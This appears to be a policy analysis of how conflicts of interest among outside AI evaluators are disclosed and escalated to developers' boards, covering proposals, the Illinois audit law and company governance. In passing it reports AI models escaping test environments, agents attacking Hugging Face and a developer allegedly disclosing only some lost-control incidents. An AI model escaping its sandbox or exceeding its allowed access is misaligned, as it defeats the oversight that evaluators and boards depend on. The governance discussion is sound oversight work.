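In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's AI Safety Institute recommends a similar minimum, proposing that evaluators flag any potential conflicts of interest in how they produce and report their results. The UK AI Security Institute describes the piece as a case for maximum transparency that still lets evaluators withhold sensitive details, such as test data on biological weapons. Publishing a tester's shareholding would hardly ever be dangerous, so this exception gives evaluators little reason to keep conflicts secret.

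The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are public bodies from Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere, calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The document deals with automated tests, and the network's members want shared ways of measuring what AI systems can do. Shared methods would make it easier for a second evaluator to repeat a conflicted evaluator's test and compare the results, but they can't show whether the first evaluator had a conflict.

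Developers' own guidance includes the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It says outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence", meaning that a second team with its own methods may catch what the developer's team missed. An evaluator could have this kind of independence and still own shares in the developer.

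OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also concentrates on test design, with lessons on how to validly assess the company's most advanced models. Better test design can leave a conflicted evaluator with less discretion, for example by fixing in advance how many attempts a model gets. But someone still has to choose the evaluator and decide what happens if it turns out to have a stake in the result.

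### Shares, fees and registers

Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding direct shares in the developer and requiring them to disclose indirect conflicts. Investing in a stock market fund that owns shares in the developer might count as an indirect conflict, but they leave the detailed rules for such cases to later work.

Many AI developers are private companies, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. An evaluator that hires someone who still holds shares would have to keep her off the audit, give her a limited role as a subcontractor, or wait until she can sell.

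The proposal also says an audit firm should not depend on any one client for a material share of its revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI evaluators could meet it because there are so few leading developers. If a firm worked only for such developers and earned the same from each, it would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10 per cent. A higher limit would be easier to meet but allow more dependence. The firm could also take on clients outside this group, provided that this work did not create new conflicts.

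Brundage and colleagues recommend several other safeguards:

- waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, in either direction;
- strict separation between audits and other services, such as consulting;
- standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor;
- public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

They accept that the shortage of experts may justify exceptions, but want auditors to explain these and disclose them prominently. A register would be especially useful when a conflict arises during an audit, because the auditor could update it the same day. The board would benefit only if someone checked the register or had a duty to send the board the update.

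The board would also receive the full audit report, as would the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public a summary. This is a better route to the board than most evaluations offer today. But the proposed report covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and documentation, with no separate entry for conflicts, so a director who read all of it might still need to check the register for them.

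Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse or lose status when the assumptions behind them change, for example because the developer has altered the model's safeguards. They don't list the auditor's independence among these assumptions. If they did, a conflict discovered after the audit would suspend its conclusions until someone had reviewed them, and the developer couldn't keep citing the audit in the meantime.

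Kalkar and colleagues think that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts. Recusal means that the person with the conflict takes no part in the work. It suits a single tester who owns shares in the developer, provided that her colleagues can do the job, but not cases where the whole evaluation organization depends on the developer. For those cases, their recommendation that regulators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator is more useful. They also warn that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

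### Audits under the Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to developers of the most compute-intensive models if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

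The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety policies and public reports, but it doesn't have to test the models. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, before releasing a model, summarise how far they were involved. The Act doesn't require these third parties to be independent. An evaluator that tests a model for biological weapons risks could therefore own shares in the developer without breaking the Act's rule for auditors.

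The Act forbids a developer to retain an auditor for the annual audit if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term would surely cover a developer's part ownership of an audit firm, but it's less clear whether it covers a large consulting contract between the two. The Act has no separate ban on consulting, no waiting period for staff and no limit on how many years the same firm may serve.

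The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and any conflicts of the personnel involved. An individual auditor's shares in the developer would therefore have to appear in the report, though they might not disqualify her firm. Subcontractors' staff should count as personnel involved in the audit, and the Act provides for some auditors to contract with technical experts. But it has no rule on conflicts of the subcontracting firm itself. If a specialist subcontractor earned most of its income from the developer but its staff had no personal stake, the auditor might conclude that there was nothing to report.

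The Act is also weak on conflicts that arise during an audit. Suppose an audit firm starts work in February 2029 with no tie to the developer, and the developer buys a tenth of the firm's shares in March. "Retain" could mean "hire", in which case the audit could continue, or "keep", in which case the developer would have to dismiss the auditor. But the Act doesn't require either company to notify anyone. If the firm delivers its report on 1 October, the developer has until 31 October to publish it, about seven months after the purchase. The report might still omit the purchase, because the duty to disclose covers the conflicts of personnel.

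Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It may redact trade secrets, information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything the law bars it from publishing. These grounds should rarely cover an auditor's shareholding. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may find it hard to check a doubtful redaction.

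The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to have an independent audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalty gives developers some reason to ask about an auditor's ties, since a court might decide that a conflicted audit was not independent. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that hides a conflict.

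The Act doesn't specify who at the developer should receive the audit report, so it could go to the manager who hired the auditor. The board may also learn of a conflict from staff, because large developers must let certain safety staff report violations of the Act anonymously. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee discovered that the developer owned part of its auditor, she could use this process or tell the state directly.

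This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a report to the board. It depends on an employee who knows about the tie, has the right kind of job and recognises a violation. The directors might not learn of the conflict until nearly three months later, and they don't have to decide anything. If an evaluator's conflict breaks no rule in the Act, it would qualify only if the employee believed that the developer's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

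The Illinois Act, Brundage and colleagues' proposals and SecureBio's principles under AEF-1 therefore send information about conflicts to different people.

| Question | SecureBio's principles | Brundage and colleagues' proposals | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What independence requires | No control by developers and no funding that depends on results | No direct shares for lead auditors, no material dependence on one client and no pay that depends on results | No financial interest in either direction and no pay that depends on results |
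| Who discloses conflicts | The evaluator | Lead auditors and others on the audit | The auditor, for its personnel |
| Disclosure to the public | In public reports | In public registers | In the redacted audit report |
| Disclosure to a regulator | No separate rule | Full audit report in some cases, with no separate entry for conflicts | Redacted audit report |
| Disclosure to management | Draft report before publication | Full audit report, with no separate entry for conflicts | Audit report, with no named recipient |
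| Disclosure to the board | No separate rule | Full audit report, with no separate entry for conflicts | No rule for the audit report; staff reports of violations at least quarterly |
| Subcontractors | No separate rule | They may hold shares if they disclose them | Conflicts of personnel only |
| Conflicts that arise during the work | No separate rule | No separate notice | No separate notice |

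### Other laws

California and New York have asked less of developers. Their laws on advanced AI, including New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment" and not an audit mandate.

Neither California nor New York required independent audits in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That comparison predates the signing of SB 813, a California bill on the private verification of AI systems. The firm also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so it lacks even the indirect route to directors that Illinois created.

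DLA Piper reports that two federal legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", and cites it as a sign that independent audits are under consideration outside Illinois. The draft is not binding, but if Congress passed an audit law, developers might be able to follow it instead of the Illinois Act, provided the federal audit requirements were substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter. A federal law that let auditors own shares in the companies they audit might not meet that standard.

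Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, including through external evaluations. But what counts as independence was still under discussion in June 2026, when the European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have. The Office planned to use their advice to develop requirements for evaluators.

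The workshop concerned evaluators that developers engage. It did not cover the independent experts whom the European Commission may appoint to conduct its own evaluations under the AI Act. If one of those experts had a conflict, it would be a problem mainly for the Commission, which appointed them. When a developer hires the evaluator, the Office would have to decide whether a conflict should be reported to the Office, to the developer's management or to its board. Requiring evaluators to be independent when they are hired would not settle this.

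### Company pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's AI tools, is an early example.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such agreements cover access, information security, legal protection, and the evaluator's independence and conflicts of interest. The agreement could require evaluators to disclose relevant financial, professional or personal ties, as financial auditors must. It could also require evaluators to rotate, so that nobody works inside the same developer long enough to become too friendly with its staff. Another risk is that the developer has too much control over the evaluator's notes and records. In a dispute over a conflict, those notes may be the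 best evidence of whether the evaluator cut its tests short.

A contract could include these terms. Few outsiders can see what the actual contracts say, though Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. A contract is also an awkward place for a duty to inform the board, because management usually negotiates it and will probably receive any disclosures that the evaluator must send to "the company".

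On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A procedure like Section 405 needs both an auditor and a board committee, but the auditor could still report a conflict to the managers who hired it rather than to the committee. The committee would need the right to receive that report directly and to decide whether the company may rely on the audit. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives outsiders no legal means of enforcing it.

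The companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, could eventually have more force. They set out how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards under these policies, and outside assessors can support both steps.

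From 2028 the Illinois Act will require large developers to publish a policy of this kind and comply with it. The policy must cover the internal governance that puts it into practice and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its policy can face the same fines as one that skips the annual audit.

A developer could therefore create the duty that the Act leaves out. For example, its policy could require an evaluator to report any breach of independence to the board's safety committee, and commit the company not to rely on the evaluator's work unless the committee agrees. If managers then hid a breach and used the work anyway, the attorney general could seek a fine. These rules would cover evaluators that test models as well as the annual auditor. The developer could later drop them, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

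## Which body at an AI developer could receive the report?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest known candidate, because it can halt a model's release and has formally asked for a delay twice. But nearly all the directors eligible for the committee also sit on the board of the company that sells the models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less financial interest in a release but cannot directly stop one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have said less about who could receive such a report.

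### What the recipient needs

A suitable recipient has no stake in the release, can delay it, can speak to evaluators and staff without going through managers, and knows enough to judge a test. In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator tells a developer on Monday that the evaluator's lead tester owns shares in the developer, which plans to launch on Friday. A director who will gain from the launch has a reason to call the shareholding minor. A committee without power over the launch can only ask the managers to wait. A committee that hears only from managers can't ask the tester's colleagues which tests she cut short. Directors who know nothing about testing can't judge whether to repeat two of the tests or all of them.

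A US audit committee also has the advantage of hiring the auditor itself. At AI developers, managers usually hire the outside evaluators. OpenAI says it coordinated a broad set of outside assessments for GPT-5. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and CNBC reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to fund their own pilot work inside the company. Little is public about who chooses or pays evaluators at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

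### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee without him. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported that the committee could from then on delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

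The committee kept this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and the committee remained part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, describes the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured. When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release.

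Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said there had been no pushback. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee stepped in, but his testimony is better evidence that a board committee has real authority than any other developer has offered.

The committee's access to information looks weaker. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the committee doesn't reliably hear about such escapes, it probably won't reliably hear about a tester's shareholding either.

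OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives staff two possible routes to directors, and an evaluator's hidden tie could fit either:

- As misconduct, a category that includes undisclosed relationships and covers suppliers and partners, the tie would go to an investigation team. The company may notify its Audit Committee if the allegation is serious enough.
- As an AI safety concern, for example a gap in red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), it would go to the Compliance team. Compliance may escalate it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

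A report of the same shareholding could therefore reach one committee, the other or neither, depending on how an employee describes it and what Compliance decides. A report that went only to the Audit Committee might not reach the directors with power over the release.

The policy also applies to anyone who provides services to OpenAI, which could include an evaluator's testers. But it asks outside workers to go to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve an OpenAI employee and isn't an emergency. A tester who discovered that a colleague owned shares would therefore report it to the evaluator first, much as a component auditor first assesses its own breach. The evaluator would then tell OpenAI "as appropriate", but would have no duty to tell the committee.

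### Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not own Anthropic shares. The trustees could warn the directors about a conflicted evaluation and eventually replace those they had elected, but that would be a slow way to stop a launch. The board has authority over managers, but two of its members, co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, also run the company.

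Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, allowed staff to report breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised a route to directors for reports about the officer's own conduct. A report about an evaluator could have stopped with the officer, who also shared responsibility for deciding whether a model was safe to release. A committee of directors elected by the Trust would be a better recipient, provided its members held little or no stock and could question evaluators directly.

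Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, both made up of the company's leaders and researchers. They have the expertise to judge a test and can easily speak to staff, but they are part of management. Alphabet, the parent company, has an Audit and Compliance Committee of independent directors. The councils could advise this committee on how much an evaluator's conflict of interest might have affected the results, and leave the decision to the directors.

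Meta's board has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, which could receive a report in the same way. But Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and controls most of its shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who delay a model. xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, ultimately answers to SpaceX's board, and Elon Musk leads both businesses. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House accord, which calls for a board committee, but a new committee would still need to be independent of these founders.

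| Body | What makes it suitable | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Power to halt a release, and a chair who researches machine learning | Separation from the company's board, known staff and a guaranteed route for evaluators |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees without shares, who can elect most directors | Direct power over a release |
| Anthropic's board | Authority over managers | Full separation from management |
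| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Expertise and easy access to staff | Separation from management |
| Audit committees at Alphabet and Meta | Independent directors | A known specialism in model testing, and protection from controlling founders |

### An internal audit function

None of these bodies can easily find evaluators' ties by itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe internal auditors, who could do some of this work. Internal auditors check an organisation's controls and report to its board, so their findings don't have to go through the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies commonly have them. The chief audit executive, who leads them, proposes an audit plan for the board to approve.

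At an AI developer, these audits could cover the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance, including who can approve a release. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because models and methods of attack change fast. They expect governance audits to cost the least, last the longest and cause little delay. Checking how a developer handles evaluators' conflicts of interest would be a governance audit.

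The function could also keep a record of those conflicts, although this goes beyond the proposal's main concerns. Each entry could list the tie, its dates, who knew about it, which tests it might have affected, and what the company decided. A manager who sees one tie at a time may reasonably call each one minor, but a complete record might show that the same evaluator had reported four in a year.

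Internal auditors could check some of the entries against the company's own files. Many AI developers are private, so they know the names of most of their direct shareholders, and the auditors could compare these with a list of testers. The accounts would show what the developer had paid each evaluator. These records wouldn't reveal shares held through an investment fund or how much the evaluator earned elsewhere, so the evaluator would still have to declare those.

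A developer can employ internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an internal head of audit work with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option because the company can give people different levels of access to secrets while keeping some outside credibility. The outside specialists would also need checking for conflicts, since an evaluator that supplied staff for the internal audit might have to record its own. Arthur Andersen's work for Enron as both internal and external auditor is a warning about combining such roles.

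Gomez and colleagues mention that employees may also hesitate to oppose a powerful founder. An internal audit function can bring a conflict to the board's attention, but directors still have to decide what to do about it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already gives directors some responsibility, because signatories must have assessments of their risk management reported to the board or an equivalent body.

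### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who regularly work with evaluators are among the people most likely to notice a conflict of interest. A dispute at OpenAI has made it harder for them to know whom they can tell. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

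Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company told him verbally, without giving details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had been given that access for her work and had asked the company to remove it.

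OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but declined to argue the details in public.

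The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the investigation followed a news article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, as the suspected source. They asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking the information, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed the researchers.

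The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and an employee could both raise sound safety concerns and break a confidentiality rule. But the researchers say the company never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Without a written explanation, their former colleagues can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired.

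OpenAI's policy on raising concerns leaves the same uncertainty. It bans retaliation against people who report through internal channels or to outside authorities, such as regulators, the police and Congress. Outside evaluators are not on its list of authorities, and the policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer hears that one of METR's testers is negotiating for a job at OpenAI. The policy would protect her if she reported this in good faith to Compliance or California's attorney general. METR might be able to remove the tester that afternoon, but the engineer might be accused of revealing confidential information about hiring if she first asked METR whether it knew.

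Contacting a director might not solve her problem. Balesni says he discussed a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with a board member before he lost his job. After the dismissals, the three researchers wrote to board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two other safety bodies. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes their request for OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would be useful whichever account of the dismissals is correct. They could expressly allow staff to tell an evaluator about a threat to its independence, as long as staff left out technical secrets.

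The company's public reply came from research leaders and didn't mention any review by the committee. The committee should want to examine for itself a dismissal connected with an evaluator's work, because managers may otherwise be judging a dispute about access to their own records.

Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give the assessors much less freedom than employees have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

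This rule may protect trade secrets, but it also seems to prevent an employee from privately warning Apollo about a conflict of interest on Apollo's team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. These protocols would help the board only if the disclosures went beyond the managers who run the programme.

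### When directors share management's interest

Even the right committee may include people who want the model released. Kolter is the only OpenAI Foundation director who does not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year, but by September 2026 OpenAI had not named one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had recently joined both boards, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

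If every director with a seat on both boards stepped out of a discussion, Kolter would have to decide alone. He might have to step out too if the report concerned Gray Swan AI, a firm he co-founded that tests the security of AI models, or one of its competitors. The committee would then have nobody left to receive the report.

One benefit of having directors sit on both boards is that they may learn about the company's deals. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but Goodfire might also hope for a better offer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. A director who knew about the takeover talks could ask whether they affected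 that work, while a member of an entirely separate committee might never hear of them.

In an earlier update, Not For Private Gain credited the attorneys general with recognising that shareholders and the public can have conflicting interests in safety decisions. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is meant to address this conflict. But the Foundation is a shareholder too, with a stake worth close to $200 billion. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper. Its directors could sincerely believe that spending this money on charitable grants would do more for humanity than the delay, and so reach the decision that shareholders would have wanted.

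A board that wants a release may also be too eager to find a conflict when an evaluator reports a problem. Suppose two evaluators each employ a former member of the developer's staff, and one reports that the model is safe while the other reports a serious danger. The directors might accept the first evaluator's tie to the developer but use the same kind of tie to reject the second evaluator's work. They could reduce this risk by deciding whether each tie is acceptable before they see either result.

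### Recipients outside the company

Regulators don't share in the profits of a release, and some can compel a company to answer questions. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI says it has been transparent about the attack and that every major AI developer has the same problem, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

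But the attorney general served a subpoena more than two months after the attack, and a launch decision usually can't wait that long. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants, so directors on the Foundation's committee may now be more reluctant to put doubts about an evaluation in writing, in case the state uses them in court.

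A regulator also needs a rule to enforce. Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, but the framework says only that the company "may" seek outside input, so OpenAI could rely on a conflicted evaluator without breaking it. California's new laws may eventually help. CNBC reports that one creates a framework for independent verification organisations and another creates a state registry of AI auditors. An authority that registers evaluators could check their work for several developers for the same hidden tie, whereas each board sees only its own company's contracts.

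If the conflict is at a subcontractor, a lead assessor is a more practical first recipient. METR came close to this role in the Hugging Face investigation, since it had contracted Greenblatt and published the report. It could have replaced him or repeated his work if he had turned out to have a financial tie to OpenAI. But a lead assessor wants to finish on time and be invited back, so it shouldn't make the final decision.

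OpenAI's four new assessors have separate agreements and no announced lead, so if Transluce discovered a conflict of interest at Goodfire, it would have no obvious place to report it except OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Managers could use this approval power to check for ties, but also to keep out critics, so a board would want to know whom they had rejected and why.

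The public can't delay a release and is often the last to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Waiting makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but there is seldom a similar reason to delay news of a tester's shareholding.

According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish its findings on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outside readers wouldn't see those findings, so if a Transluce tester had a stake in OpenAI, the company's directors might be the only people outside management who could question them.

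## How should an AI developer escalate an evaluator's conflict?

A developer could adapt Section 405 of the accountants' ethics code, which lets an auditor use a subcontracted firm's work after a breach only if the client's board agrees. The evaluator would report any new tie in writing, someone outside the team that wants the release would assess the tie, and the safety committee would decide whether the developer could still rely on the evaluator's work. No developer seems to have published a full procedure like this.

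Anthropic has published the closest precedent. According to Anthropic (2026), since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the external reviewers the company chooses for its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The Trust can also request such a review, and the company must brief it regularly. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans for at least one "disinterested" outside reviewer once models can automate or greatly speed up AI research. But approving a reviewer at the start doesn't address conflicts that arise later, such as a contract the reviewer signs the next month.

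OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors include protocols on conflict disclosures, but it isn't clear that these disclosures reach the board. In August, after models escaped the limits of two outside tests, OpenAI (2026) promised clearer processes for notifying the company of incidents and escalating them. OpenAI could use the same processes for conflicts of interest, though it mentioned only incidents.

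The adapted procedure has seven steps. "Inference" marks a proposal that goes beyond the published sources.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The contract obliges the evaluator and its subcontractors to report new ties | Section 405 makes the lead auditor ask component auditors about their independence; a continuing duty at every level is inference |
| 2. The evaluator sends a written notice | Section 405; sending it to the committee as well as the company's managers is inference |
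| 3. Someone outside the release team assesses the tie | Section 405 gives this job to the lead auditor; the choice of a replacement is inference |
| 4. The same person sorts the case by severity and by how far the release depends on the work | Section 405 allows slower reporting of less significant breaches; sorting by reliance is inference |
| 5. The safety committee receives a written report | Section 405; some of the contents are inference |
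| 6. The committee accepts the work, requires re-performance, replaces the evaluator or sets the result aside | Section 405 for the power to refuse and the use of remedies; the four separate choices are inference |
| 7. The developer keeps a record and publishes a notice | The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose conflicts; a notice from the developer is inference |

### The contract and the notice

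In an invented case, a developer plans to release a model on 18 March 2027. An outside evaluator gives the model 120 hacking tasks between 15 and 26 February and reports that it completed 24. The developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards for a score of 30. On 1 March, the evaluator's head of testing learns that her chief executive signed a $3 million contract with the same developer on 8 February to build training environments for its models. The evaluator earned $200,000 for the test. The chief executive also approved the final grades.

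An evaluator can't report a tie if it doesn't know which companies and dates matter. Under Section 405, the lead auditor must tell a component auditor what the component auditor needs to know to comply, such as which related companies count and how long it must stay independent. A developer could similarly give its evaluators a list of its affiliates and largest investors.

Section 405 also requires individual auditors to tell their own firm about certain ties. IESBA's examples include having an immediate family member who is a director of the client's group. An evaluator's testers should likewise tell the evaluator about such ties. The evaluator should write these duties into its contracts with subcontractors, and they should write them into contracts with their own subcontractors, because Section 405 does not extend as far down the subcontracting chain.

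The duty should last as long as the developer relies on the results. In a group audit, the component auditor's duty ends sooner, when the lead auditor issues the report. But a developer may cite a safety test for months. If the evaluator wins a large contract from the developer in the second month, it has a reason not to correct a mistake it discovers in the third.

Confidentiality clauses could hinder conflict reporting. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The excerpts make the contract's terms confidential and require OpenAI's approval before an assessor publishes anything. They include no clause on conflicts of interest, though the full contracts may. A subcontractor bound by such terms might hesitate to tell the lead assessor about its own work for the developer. The contract should therefore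 expressly permit conflict notices to the lead assessor and the safety committee.

In the invented case, the developer signed both contracts, so it could have discovered the tie before the evaluator's head of testing did. Its purchasing staff could check every new supplier against a list of current evaluators. The check would cost very little and might have stopped the training contract or led the developer to choose a different evaluator before the test began. It wouldn't reveal testers' shares or job offers, so the evaluator's own duty to report would still matter.

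The evaluator should send its notice within one working day of learning about the tie, because a one-week deadline could outlast the test. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

In one of the two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in August, the AI Security Institute discovered on 28 July that models had gone beyond the limits of its test. It contained the activity within about an hour but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. That delay may be reasonable when an evaluator has to work out what several models did on the internet, but a conflict of interest usually needs less investigation. The evaluator can send the basic facts first and the details later.

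The notice should go to a named officer outside the release team and, at the same time, to the safety committee's secretary. The committee doesn't have to act on every notice, but its secretary will know about each one. In the invented case, the head of testing sends her notice on 2 March.

### Assessing the tie

A lead auditor has its own reputation at stake when it reviews a component auditor's breach. Most AI evaluations have no lead, so the developer needs someone else to review an evaluator's breach. The head of internal audit would be a good choice, because internal auditors report directly to the board under the proposal by Gomez and colleagues. But at a young company the head of internal audit may own shares too, and is unlikely to be an expert in hacking tests. A technical expert from a university or another evaluator should help with the assessment and sign it. Neither person's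 pay should depend on the launch.

They apply the informed third party test and work out how the tie could have affected the results. In the invented case, the training contract was worth 15 times the testing fee and was in force throughout the testing. The chief executive who signed it could also change the grades. An informed outsider would probably doubt his objectivity, even if the testers knew nothing about the contract.

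Managers could also use a conflict of interest as an excuse to discard a result they don't like. Suppose the evaluator had reported that the model completed 34 tasks, which would have required the developer to add the stronger safeguards. Managers who had ignored the training contract until then might decide that it disqualified the evaluator.

The best protection is to let a worrying result stand until another test contradicts it. The developer would have to act on that result in the meantime, so managers would gain nothing from an accusation unless the retest supported them. This rule could delay a safe model by two weeks or more, but it is fair for the developer to bear that delay because it chose the evaluator and could have checked its ties beforehand.

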